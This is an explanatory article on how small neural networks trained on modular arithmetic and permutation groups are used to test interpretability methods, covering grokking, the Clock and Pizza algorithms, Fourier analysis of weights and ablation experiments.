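# Networks trained on modular arithmetic and finite groups as a test of interpretability methods

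## The task, the networks and what counts as a known answer

A neural network multiplies its input by tables of adjustable numbers, called weights, applies a simple nonlinear step, and multiplies again. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained weights carry out, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover it.

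When a researcher claims that part of a large language model does a particular job, there is usually no known answer to check the claim against. Researchers therefore often test their methods on very small networks trained on modular addition or on multiplication in a finite group, which mathematicians have long understood. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) calls modular addition "a standard testbed for toy interpretability research". A method that fails on such a small network is hard to trust on a large one. The value of a success is harder to judge and depends on how much researchers know about the small networks.

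### Clock hours and permutations

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock add modulo 12. A train that leaves at 11 and takes 5 hours arrives at 4, the remainder when 16 is divided by 12. The possible remainders run from 0 to 11, with 12 o'clock counting as 0.

The twelve hours form a finite group, which is a finite set with an associative operation (here addition modulo 12), an identity element that changes nothing (0) and an inverse for every element (5 and 7 undo each other, since 5 + 7 = 0). The group is called cyclic because adding 1 repeatedly reaches every element.

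Permutations form groups too. Three objects in a row have six permutations, and "multiplying" two of them means carrying out one after the other. The order matters. Swapping the first two places of A B C and then the last two gives B C A, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. The group of these six permutations is called S₃. Most of the experiments on permutations use S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects.

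A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 on a clock. Adding a fixed hour to each member gives a coset. Adding 1 gives 1, 4, 7 and 10, and adding 2 gives 2, 5, 8 and 11. The cosets divide the clock into equal parts that don't overlap. In S₃, the two permutations that leave the third object in place form a subgroup. Multiplying them on the left by a fixed permutation gives a left coset, which contains all the permutations that send the third object to a particular place. Multiplying them on the right gives a right coset, which contains all the permutations that send a particular object to third place. On the clock, left and right cosets are the same because the order of addition doesn't matter.

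The remaining idea from algebra is the representation, which assigns a matrix to every group element so that multiplying the matrices mirrors the group operation: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On the clock, hour a can be represented by a rotation by 2πka/12, whose matrix has the entries cos(2πka/12) and ±sin(2πka/12). The whole number k is the frequency, which is the number of times these waves repeat as a goes once round the dial. With k = 1, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, as on a real clock. With k = 4, each hour is a turn of 120 degrees, so hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 all get the same matrix, and the representation shows only which coset an hour belongs to. This can't happen with a prime modulus p, because every frequency from 1 to p−1 then gives all p numbers different matrices. Most of the experiments use primes such as 59, 97 and 113.

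A representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits its matrices into smaller independent blocks. The obvious representation of S₃, as 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates, is reducible because shuffling never moves the vector (1, 1, 1). Splitting off that direction leaves a set of 2 × 2 matrices, the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, which do not split further. S₃ has two other irreducible representations, both made of single numbers. The trivial representation sends every permutation to 1. The sign representation sends a permutation to 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number.

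Each of these matrices has a character, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is largest when the matrix is the identity. For the clock, the character is 2cos(2πka/12), which peaks at a = 0. A network could therefore score a candidate answer c by the character of the matrix for abc⁻¹, which is highest when c is correct. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that trained networks do this.

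To look for such waves in a network, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform. It rewrites a list of p numbers f(0), …, f(p−1) as a sum of waves, by computing for each k

f̂(k) = Σₜ f(t)·e^(−2πikt/p), with t running from 0 to p−1.

The size of f̂(k) measures how much of the wave with frequency k the list contains. On the clock, the list 1, −1, 1, −1, ... contains only the frequency k = 6. For p = 113, the transform rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. That makes 113 components, as many as the list has entries, and no information is lost. Weights that look like noise individually may together form a sum of a few waves. A trained modular-addition network uses only a few frequencies, called its key frequencies. For groups that are not cyclic, a more general transform uses irreducible representations in place of frequencies.

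### The two networks

Most of the research uses one of two designs. The first is a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one to add modulo 113. The input is a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry a weighted mixture of these lists to the position of the equals sign, with weights that can depend on the input. The result passes to 512 hidden units. Each computes its own weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. Further matrices turn the result into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest logit is the network's prediction. Training used 30% of all pairs, about 3,800 sums.

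The other design has no attention. In the version Chughtai and colleagues used, the left and right group elements have separate embeddings of 256 numbers each, because they play different roles in S₅. Both embeddings feed a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, and a final matrix produces one logit per group element. The researchers trained the network on 40% of the multiplication table, which has 14,400 entries for S₅.

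Both networks receive each element as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that element's own position. Nothing in this input indicates that 57 is closer to 58 than to 3, or that a permutation rearranges anything. Any structure found inside the networks must therefore come from training.

### How grokking came to light

Interpretability researchers came to study these networks because of an accidental discovery. At OpenAI, Power, Burda and colleagues were training small transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables (*Grokking*, 2022). The networks memorised the entries they were given and, as expected, did badly on the rest. Then, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team member running one of the networks went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. When someone next checked, the network was answering unseen cases correctly.

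The team named the effect grokking, after a word that the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for complete understanding. A network groks when it fits its training data early but starts to answer unseen cases correctly only much later. In the best-known run, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely changed before step 100,000 and approached 100% near step one million.

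Networks generalised much sooner with more training data. For S₅, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing one more percent raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappeared. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other training techniques. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training entries, even when given 95% of the table.

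Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of some trained networks in two dimensions. The numbers lay on a ring for modular addition, and the permutations in S₅ fell into clusters, each of which was a coset. The plots hinted at structure but did not explain how the networks computed their answers, and that unanswered question drew in interpretability researchers.

Why grokking happens is still in dispute. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, yet the million-step run at OpenAI used no weight decay. *Omnigrok* (2022) describes inducing grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, usually in a weaker form, so the effect is not limited to arithmetic. The most instructive recent result is a failure to grok, reported by Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*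 (2026). They kept the standard modulo-97 setup and changed only the split, so that (a, b) and (b, a) always landed on the same side. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, accuracy on unseen pairs never recovered. This is less surprising given that a random half-and-half split puts about three quarters of all unordered pairs into training in at least one order, while the symmetric split includes only half.

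Tian and colleagues explain grokking in general by the geometry of the weights that give low loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers, which training reduces). Their explanation relies on a conjecture, but the counterexample holds without it. The networks that never generalised still concentrated mildly on certain frequencies, a pattern that on its own would have misled interpretability researchers by suggesting progress.

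### Why researchers test methods here

A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, few enough for a laptop to run them all. Researchers can therefore measure the network's accuracy and the behaviour of any single neuron without sampling error, which no one can do for a language model.

Training also takes little compute. The OpenAI team could repeat its experiments quickly on a single graphics processor. Later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on S₅ and another 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, checked their findings about one transformer on 150 others. Runs like these typically differ in the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, and comparing them shows whether a mechanism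 is common or specific to one run. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained has roughly 227,000 weights, which fit in less than a megabyte, so a researcher can keep every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at some moment in training) and watch a structure form. Nanda and colleagues released their checkpoints for download.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) called algorithmic data of this kind "ideal for benchmarking mechanistic interpretability methods" because mathematicians understand it well. Group theory supplies candidates for what a neuron might respond to, such as frequencies, representations and cosets, while researchers studying language models have no such list.

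This setting is also easier than most for interpretability methods. Stander and colleagues analysed only fully grokked networks because these have often formed clean circuits that are easier to interpret. That is a sensible way to start, but it means that a method's results here come from favourable cases. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do.

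### The task answer and the mechanism

Mathematicians understand these datasets well, but this does not mean that the networks trained on them are also well understood.

The task answer is the correct output for an input, which anyone can work out in advance by arithmetic. For example, 57 + 90 is 34 modulo 113. The mechanism is how a particular network arrives at 34. It might look the sum up in a memorised table, count, or add angles on a circle using sines and cosines, as in the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues attributed to their transformer. All of these give 34, so identifying the mechanism requires empirical study of that particular network, and the findings can be wrong or incomplete.

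In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks with perfect accuracy on the same modular sums can compute the answers differently. Both mechanisms in the title require circular embeddings, which only 34.31% of their one-layer transformers had. Researchers disagree more sharply about networks trained on permutations. Chughtai and colleagues wrote of comparing networks with a "known ground truth", but they had obtained that truth by reverse engineering networks of the same kind. Stander and colleagues used the same setup and groups but proposed a different mechanism, which makes the original account a weak standard for testing interpretability methods.

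Incompleteness is harder to notice than error, because an incomplete account may contain no false statements. Yip and colleagues pointed out that the well-known description of how networks do modular addition covered the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs but didn't explain how the layer turned one into the other. Stander and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat proposed mechanisms "as theories until they have been thoroughly tested".

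### Experiments on a mechanism

Finding a pattern in the weights is a first step, but the pattern may not affect the network's output. To learn whether it does, a researcher has to intervene on the network.

Ablation removes part of the computation, for instance by setting a neuron or a frequency to zero, and measures how much worse the output gets. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 59 under a penalty on long connections, and it formed three separate modules. The full network scored 100%, and removing one module cut accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which. The network therefore needs every module, but this result doesn't establish what each one computes. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a kind of majority vote, which is plausible, though accuracy would drop in much the same way if the modules divided the labour differently.

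An interchange intervention is a stricter test than ablation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, an explanation might claim that a value in a clock-adding network holds the sum a + b. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 3 + 4 but inserts the value from its run on 8 + 6. If the claim is right, the output should change from 7 to 2. If the value holds only the first number, the network will in effect add 8 and 4, and the output should be 0. Ablating the value would disrupt the network in both cases, so it could not show which claim is right.

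### What a fair test of a method needs

So far we have discussed judging an explanation of one network. Using these networks to judge a method, meaning a general procedure for producing or checking explanations, requires more than judging a single explanation.

The mechanism has to be known independently of the method being tested. If researchers established a mechanism by Fourier analysis, the results of a new tool that begins with a Fourier transform will tend to match theirs even if the tool is poor. Independent knowledge can come from interventions, from a proof about the actual weights, or from building a network with a planted mechanism. For trained networks, this knowledge is often partial, and conclusions from a test should then be limited to what the independent evidence covers.

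The test also needs rival explanations for the method to reject, since a method that accepts every explanation will accept the true one too. Good rivals are similar to each other, such as two mechanisms that give the same outputs and use the same circular embeddings, or a representation-based and a coset-based account of the same neurons. The disputes described above leave the correct answers less settled, but they are useful here because they supply wrong explanations that competent people found convincing.

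Finally, the test needs a score, preferably one fixed before anyone sees the results. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists the lack of accepted measures for whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful among the field's main problems. Matching the network's outputs is not enough. Running a network on every possible pair of inputs records its behaviour perfectly but, as Yip and colleagues argue, gives no understanding of how it works. They therefore measure how much an explanation captures by how much it reduces the computation needed to guarantee the network's behaviour on all inputs.

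## A one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113

Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found that the numbers lay on a ring. Nanda and colleagues analyzed the weights of one trained transformer and proposed a step-by-step procedure for how it uses such a ring to add. This procedure is now usually called the Clock algorithm. Later research on these networks mostly extends or disputes that account.

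### The training run

The transformer introduced above has four attention heads and 512 hidden units. It was trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the other 70%. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (full passes through the training data), with one update per epoch. Weight decay was 1, a hundred times the optimiser's default.

Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. In *Grokking on modular addition*, 575-lab's public replication of this setup, accuracy passed 99% on the training pairs at epoch 136 and 90% on unseen pairs at epoch 10,017.

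### From two angles to 113 scores

The algorithm begins by placing each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network stores this angle as two coordinates, cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa). It doesn't need to compute them, because the embedding matrix is a lookup table and training can put any values in it.

Next the network has to add the two angles. Rotating by one angle and then by another is the same as rotating by their sum, so the rotation matrices for a and b multiply to the rotation matrix for a + b. Multiplying them out and comparing the first columns gives the angle-addition identities:

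cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder. Adding 113 to a number adds exactly k full turns to its angle, so 120 and 7 have the same angle. The multiplication is harder, because each product combines something that depends on a with something that depends on b, and weighted sums alone can't produce that. The network needs its nonlinear parts, attention and the ReLU layer, to compute these products.

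The last step compares the angle of the sum with the angle of every candidate answer c:

cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))·cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))·sin(wₖc)

For a given c, the values cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are constants, which the output weights can store. The score is therefore a weighted sum of two values that the network has already computed. It equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c.

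The network does all this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. In this run the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so the logit for c is roughly

Σₖ αₖ·cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113), with k running over 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where each αₖ is a weight for that frequency. Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication. The name Clock comes from Zhong and colleagues.

### Working out 70 + 50

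The correct answer to 70 + 50 is 7, since 120 − 113 = 7. At frequency 14, the number a is at 14a/113 of a full turn. That puts 70 at 242.1 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees, which add up to 312.2 degrees. This is also the angle for 7, so 7 scores 1. The angle for 8 is 44.6 degrees away, so 8 scores 0.71.

So frequency 14 separates 7 from its neighbour quite well, but it barely separates 7 from 15, which is 3.2 degrees away on this circle and scores 0.998. Every other frequency has the same weakness. Because 113 is prime, stepping through the numbers at any frequency visits all 113 points of the circle, so some wrong answer always lands next to the correct one. That wrong answer is different for each frequency, except that k and 113 − k share the same one. This table gives the scores with all five weights set to 1 (totals were added before rounding).

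| Frequency | Answer 7 | Answer 8 | Answer 15 | Answer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Answer 8 scores far below the winning answer, and frequency 35 alone is enough to break the near-tie between 15 and the winning answer. The next-highest scores are for 23 and 104, at about 2.59, roughly half the winning score.

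The network can use five frequencies rather than fifty because only a few are needed to score the correct answer well above every wrong one. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their bound gives four randomly chosen frequencies at least an even chance of separating the correct answer from every wrong one by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. A single frequency can also work, but McCracken and colleagues found that training rarely produces such solutions, which leave very small gaps between the scores of right and wrong answers.

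### Waves in the weights

This shows only that a network could add in this way. Nanda and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence that the trained network does, starting with the waves in its weights.

The discrete Fourier transform of the embedding matrix had only six frequencies of notable size, whereas random weights would spread over all 56. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five of the six, called the key frequencies. Waves at these frequencies also appeared in the attention weights and the hidden units. For example, one hidden unit repeats with frequency 42 as a and b vary.

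The logits, as functions of a and b, can be written as a sum of 12,769 products of waves. Only 20 of these products had a significant size, four for each key frequency (cosine times cosine, cosine times sine, sine times cosine, and sine times sine).

Nanda and colleagues were right to call this evidence only suggestive, because a network may hardly use a pattern that is clear in its weights. In this transformer, the sixth frequency is clear in the embedding, but the rest of the network hardly uses it.

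### From the hidden units to the logits

The output of the ReLU layer passes through two consecutive matrices to produce the logits, and these multiply to a single matrix of 113 × 512 weights. A second path bypasses the ReLU layer, but accuracy did not change when the researchers cut it. With a matrix of this shape, the logits could depend on up to 113 independent combinations of the 512 hidden units, but they depend almost entirely on ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When the researchers subtracted those ten components from the matrix, the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm, a measure of its overall size.

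The algorithm predicts what those numbers should be: cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) for each key frequency, up to a scale factor. To check, the researchers computed the ten numbers for all inputs and took their Fourier transforms. The cosine at frequency 14, for instance, came out as

44.6·cos(w₁₄a)·cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6·sin(w₁₄a)·sin(w₁₄b)

plus smaller terms. The angle-addition identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these are close. Across the ten numbers, the predicted wave explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance, meaning the variation from one input to another.

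The logits themselves fitted too. There are about 1.44 million of them, 113 for each pair of inputs, and the sum of five cosines with five fitted weights explained 95% of their variance. The formula even beat the network it describes. Its loss on unseen pairs was 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, against 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the network. (Loss here is the average of −ln of the probability given to the correct answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives 4.73.)

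### Single neurons and attention heads

The ten numbers are sums over many hidden units. Nanda and colleagues also fitted each unit separately, using squares and products of sines and cosines at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 units, such a formula explained more than 85% of the variance. The units also formed groups by frequency. The 44 units at frequency 14 influence the logits only through the cosine and sine at that frequency, and the same holds for the groups at the other key frequencies. The network therefore runs five nearly separate calculations and adds the results at the end.

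Some of the multiplication happens earlier, in the attention heads. Each head mixes values from a and b, and the share that a receives is about

0.5 + α·(cos(wₖa) − cos(wₖb)) + β·(sin(wₖa) − sin(wₖb)),

with one frequency and its own α and β for each head. This formula explained 98 to 99% of the variance. The share then multiplies values that are themselves made of sines and cosines, so the output can contain products such as cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb).

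Two heads work like this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two both use frequency 42, but with opposite patterns, so that when one attends more to a, the other attends more to b by the same amount. Their outputs are otherwise almost identical, so the products cancel when the outputs are added, leaving only the plain sines and cosines at all five key frequencies. The researchers suspect that these two heads only amplify the embeddings, which weight decay keeps small. If so, attention supplies products for only two of the five key frequencies, and most of the multiplication at 14, 41 and 42 must happen in the ReLU layer.

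### Removing and replacing parts

The researchers also ran ablations, replacing or removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 hidden units replaced by their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hidden layer reduced to the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hidden layer reduced to waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
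| Logits reduced to the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The ten directions removed from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network worse than guessing. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

The logits consist almost entirely of waves at the key frequencies, so deleting those waves was bound to ruin the answers, whatever mechanism had produced them. The changes to the hidden layer are a stronger test because they show which part of its activity the answers depend on.

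The improvements are small in absolute terms. Cutting the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ raises the probability of the correct answer from about 0.9999998 to 0.9999999. The improvements also show that the explanation is incomplete, because it could not do better than the network without leaving out something the network does. Nanda and colleagues regard the omitted part as remnants of memorisation, which is plausible, but the ablations show only that the network does not need it.

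The findings held in four more transformers trained with other seeds. Each used three or four key frequencies, a different set every time. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. Even with the same seed, data and settings, 575-lab got four key frequencies in one run and five in another, which it attributes to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor.

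Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network they trained with weight decay used some version of the algorithm if it generalised, including two-layer transformers and networks trained on other moduli. The cosine formula sometimes fit much less closely, though. It explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits of one network trained on 80% of the pairs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeated the frequency ablations on networks that add modulo 31, with randomly drawn frequencies as a control. Some of these networks had learned under a different training rule. They also depended on their leading frequencies, but the dependence was spread over more of them.

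### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished network's key frequencies, they could use the saved checkpoints to trace how the mechanism had formed, and they defined two measures for doing so.

Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the logits' constant term and their waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low once the Clock mechanism works, even if other parts of the network still make the answers worse.

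Excluded loss reverses this by deleting only the key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs. A network that has memorised the sums should perform almost as well as before, because the memorised sums should be spread over all frequencies, but a network that relies on the Clock algorithm should fail even on pairs it trained on.

Together, the measures divide the run into three phases:

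- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, and restricted loss stayed high. The network fitted the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training loss and test loss were both flat. Meanwhile excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on the Clock mechanism even for sums it had already memorised.
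- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss suddenly dropped. Excluded loss levelled off, the weights shrank sharply, and the embedding and output weights concentrated on fewer frequencies.

The mechanism had largely formed before the jump in test accuracy that makes grokking look like a sudden insight. Until that jump, what the network had memorised still contributed to the logits. These contributions favoured the correct answer on training pairs, but on unseen pairs they were noise large enough to outweigh the Clock's answer. Restricted loss is calculated with this noise removed, so it could fall thousands of epochs before test loss did.

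The replication by 575-lab shows the build-up at individual frequencies. The embeddings formed a clean circle at frequency 34 by epoch 4,100, less than halfway to the jump. Circles at frequencies 21, 44 and 26 followed between epochs 8,400 and 10,300. Frequency 6 grew for a while and then almost vanished, although it became a key frequency in the other run with the same seed.

### The role of weight decay

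Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift to weight decay, which favours the Clock mechanism because it can produce the same answers with smaller weights than a memorised list. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, so the mechanism apparently didn't form at all.

This explanation also accounts for the results with other moduli. A memorised list grows with the number of training pairs, while the Clock mechanism stays about the same size. With a modulus of 53, 30% of the pairs is only about 840 sums, which are easy to memorise, and the networks generalised only after the researchers raised weight decay to 5. With a modulus of 401, 30% is about 48,000 sums, and the networks generalised at once. The replication also fits this pattern, since its network for modulus 53 trained on half of all pairs and grokked with a weight decay of only 1.

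Lin and Wang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. They briefly raised or lowered weight decay before a network had generalised, then restored the old value. Early interventions had no consistent effect. Later, while accuracy on unseen data was still at chance, raising weight decay brought generalisation forward and lowering it delayed generalisation. The pattern appeared in three tasks, including modular addition. Weight decay therefore affects the hidden progress as well as the final cleanup.

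### How far the two measures reach

Researchers can normally compute restricted and excluded loss only in hindsight, because computing them for epoch 3,000 requires knowing which frequencies the network will use at epoch 40,000. Nanda and colleagues mention that one can instead compute excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value, and they report similar curves. They also acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

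On other tasks, restricted loss may start to fall only shortly before test loss does. Lin and Wang adapted it to a task where a network decides whether two numbers are both even or both odd. The adapted measure began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, at the end of a plateau thousands of epochs long.

Another objection is that a measure built from the final mechanism will naturally describe training in terms of that mechanism. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found hidden progress with a test that doesn't presuppose any frequencies. They trained fully connected networks to add modulo 31 and, at various points, fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations using only the training pairs. In all 20 runs, the new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. Training loss varied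 by less than 8% while the network's own accuracy on those pairs rose from zero to above 90%. Their training method differs from the usual one, so the timings don't carry over to the transformer, but the result supports the claim that useful structure can form well before a network answers unseen cases correctly.

The exact phases are less certain. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides grokking into three phases, but different ones. It argues that the training loss drives the cleanup of the network's frequencies soon after memorisation, while the weights are still growing. Weight decay acts alone only in a slow final phase, when test accuracy is already near 100%. In the run by Nanda and colleagues, the weights shrank throughout circuit formation and cleanup. In both accounts, structure forms gradually after memorisation, but the accounts differ on what drives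 it.

### What the evidence leaves open

The biggest gap in this explanation is how the ReLU layer works. The Clock algorithm needs products of sines and cosines, and a ReLU unit can't multiply. Nanda and colleagues showed that the outputs of most units resemble squares and products, and that the right combinations of units yield cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)). Their measurements don't explain how the layer produces these outputs, which Yip and colleagues later set out to do.

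The fit to the logits has a different weakness, since more than one internal computation can produce it. Yip and colleagues examined a transformer that adds modulo 59 and whose attention is fixed to weight a and b equally, so its attention heads cannot multiply. Zhong and colleagues had attributed the Pizza algorithm to such networks. It averages two points on a circle and requires only absolute values, whereas the Clock requires products. Yet the Clock's formula explained 98% of the variance in this network's logits, while the Pizza's formula explained only 86%.

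By that standard, the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for their transformer cannot establish that it follows the Clock algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests one reason, hypothesizing that several architectures all turn two angles into the angle of their sum and differ only in the intermediate steps. The logits come after those steps, so distinguishing the mechanisms requires evidence from inside the network. For the transformer that adds modulo 113, that evidence is good for the embeddings, the attention heads and the output weights, and weakest for the ReLU layer, where most of the multiplication would have to happen.

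## Two accounts of how transformers add modulo 59

Zhong and colleagues examined two small transformers that add modulo 59. They concluded that one uses the Clock algorithm and the other uses a new mechanism, the Pizza algorithm. In 2025, researchers mainly at McGill University re-examined both networks and concluded that they work the same way.

The two transformers are almost identical. Each has one layer, 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 hidden units, and each was trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs. Model A has constant attention, so every head gives a and b equal weight whatever their values, while Model B has ordinary learned attention. Zhong and colleagues call Model A a Pizza and Model B a Clock (the opening of their fourth section swaps the labels by mistake).

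Learned attention can supply some of the products that the Clock needs, but Model A's constant attention can only add the embeddings, so Model A needed a different explanation.

### Averaging two points on a circle

On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5, but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 11, which also add up to 6 modulo 12, lies on the opposite side, towards 9. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum modulo 12 lie on one line through the centre. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

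For modulus 59 and frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/59. Averaging the coordinates of a and b gives

½·(cos(2πka/59) + cos(2πkb/59)) = cos(πk(a−b)/59)·cos(πk(a+b)/59)

½·(sin(2πka/59) + sin(2πkb/59)) = cos(πk(a−b)/59)·sin(πk(a+b)/59)

The midpoint is D·(cos t, sin t), where D is the shared factor cos(πk(a−b)/59) and t is the angle πk(a+b)/59. Its direction depends on a+b, and its distance from the centre depends on a−b. But t is only half the required angle, and a negative D puts the midpoint on the wrong side of the centre.

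Absolute values solve both. Subtracting the absolute value of the second coordinate from that of the first gives |D|·(|cos t| − |sin t|), and |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives roughly |D|·sin 2t. A ReLU layer can do this easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The last step is the same as in the Clock, and the logit for a candidate answer c comes out as

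Q(a, b, c) ≈ |cos(πk(a−b)/59)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/59).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

Trained networks use more terms than this recipe. Zhong and colleagues traced one circle through a fully connected network related to Model A and found that 44 hidden units process it. The weighted sum of those units was close to a pure wave at the doubled angle. They also proved that any weighted sum of the four sines and cosines that is symmetric in a and b contains the factor cos(πk(a−b)/59). They therefore define the Pizza by its pattern of outputs, so networks with different internal wiring can count as Pizzas.

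### Covering the blind spots

On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. An averaging network can't distinguish these pairs at that frequency. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

Model A's three main frequencies are 17, 3 and 44. As an example, the inputs 10 and 36 differ by 26 and add up to 46. This table gives the Pizza scores for the correct answer, 46, and for 7, assuming all three frequencies have equal weight. Under that assumption, 7 and 26 tie for the highest score among the wrong answers.

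| Frequency | Factor | Answer 46 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Total | | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Frequency 17 contributes almost nothing, so the result depends almost entirely on the other two frequencies. The correct answer still scores highest, but only by 0.07. If the two inputs were equal, all three factors would be 1 and the margin would be 1.06.

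Model A also has three extra circles that compensate for these gaps. Each has double the frequency of a main circle, which brings numbers that were opposite each other close together. The midpoint on such a circle already has the full angle of a + b, so the network can use it without an absolute value. The extra circle's score is −cos(2πk(a−b)/59)·cos(2πk(a+b−c)/59). For inputs 26 apart and k = 17, the factor in front is 0.999, so the extra circle is strongest where the main one fails. In the finished network, removing all three extra circles lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In another constant-attention network, removing one similar circle after 600 epochs of training lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles form early to fill the gaps and that weight decay later makes them redundant.

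To check for blind spots directly, Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to a single circle and left the rest of the network unchanged. They call this circle isolation. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and at certain differences between a and b it fell to zero. Model B's accuracy under the same treatment did not depend on the difference. With the six strongest directions of the embedding, which make up three circles, Model B scored 100% and Model A 91.4%. (The 99.7% above is also for three of Model A's circles, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.)

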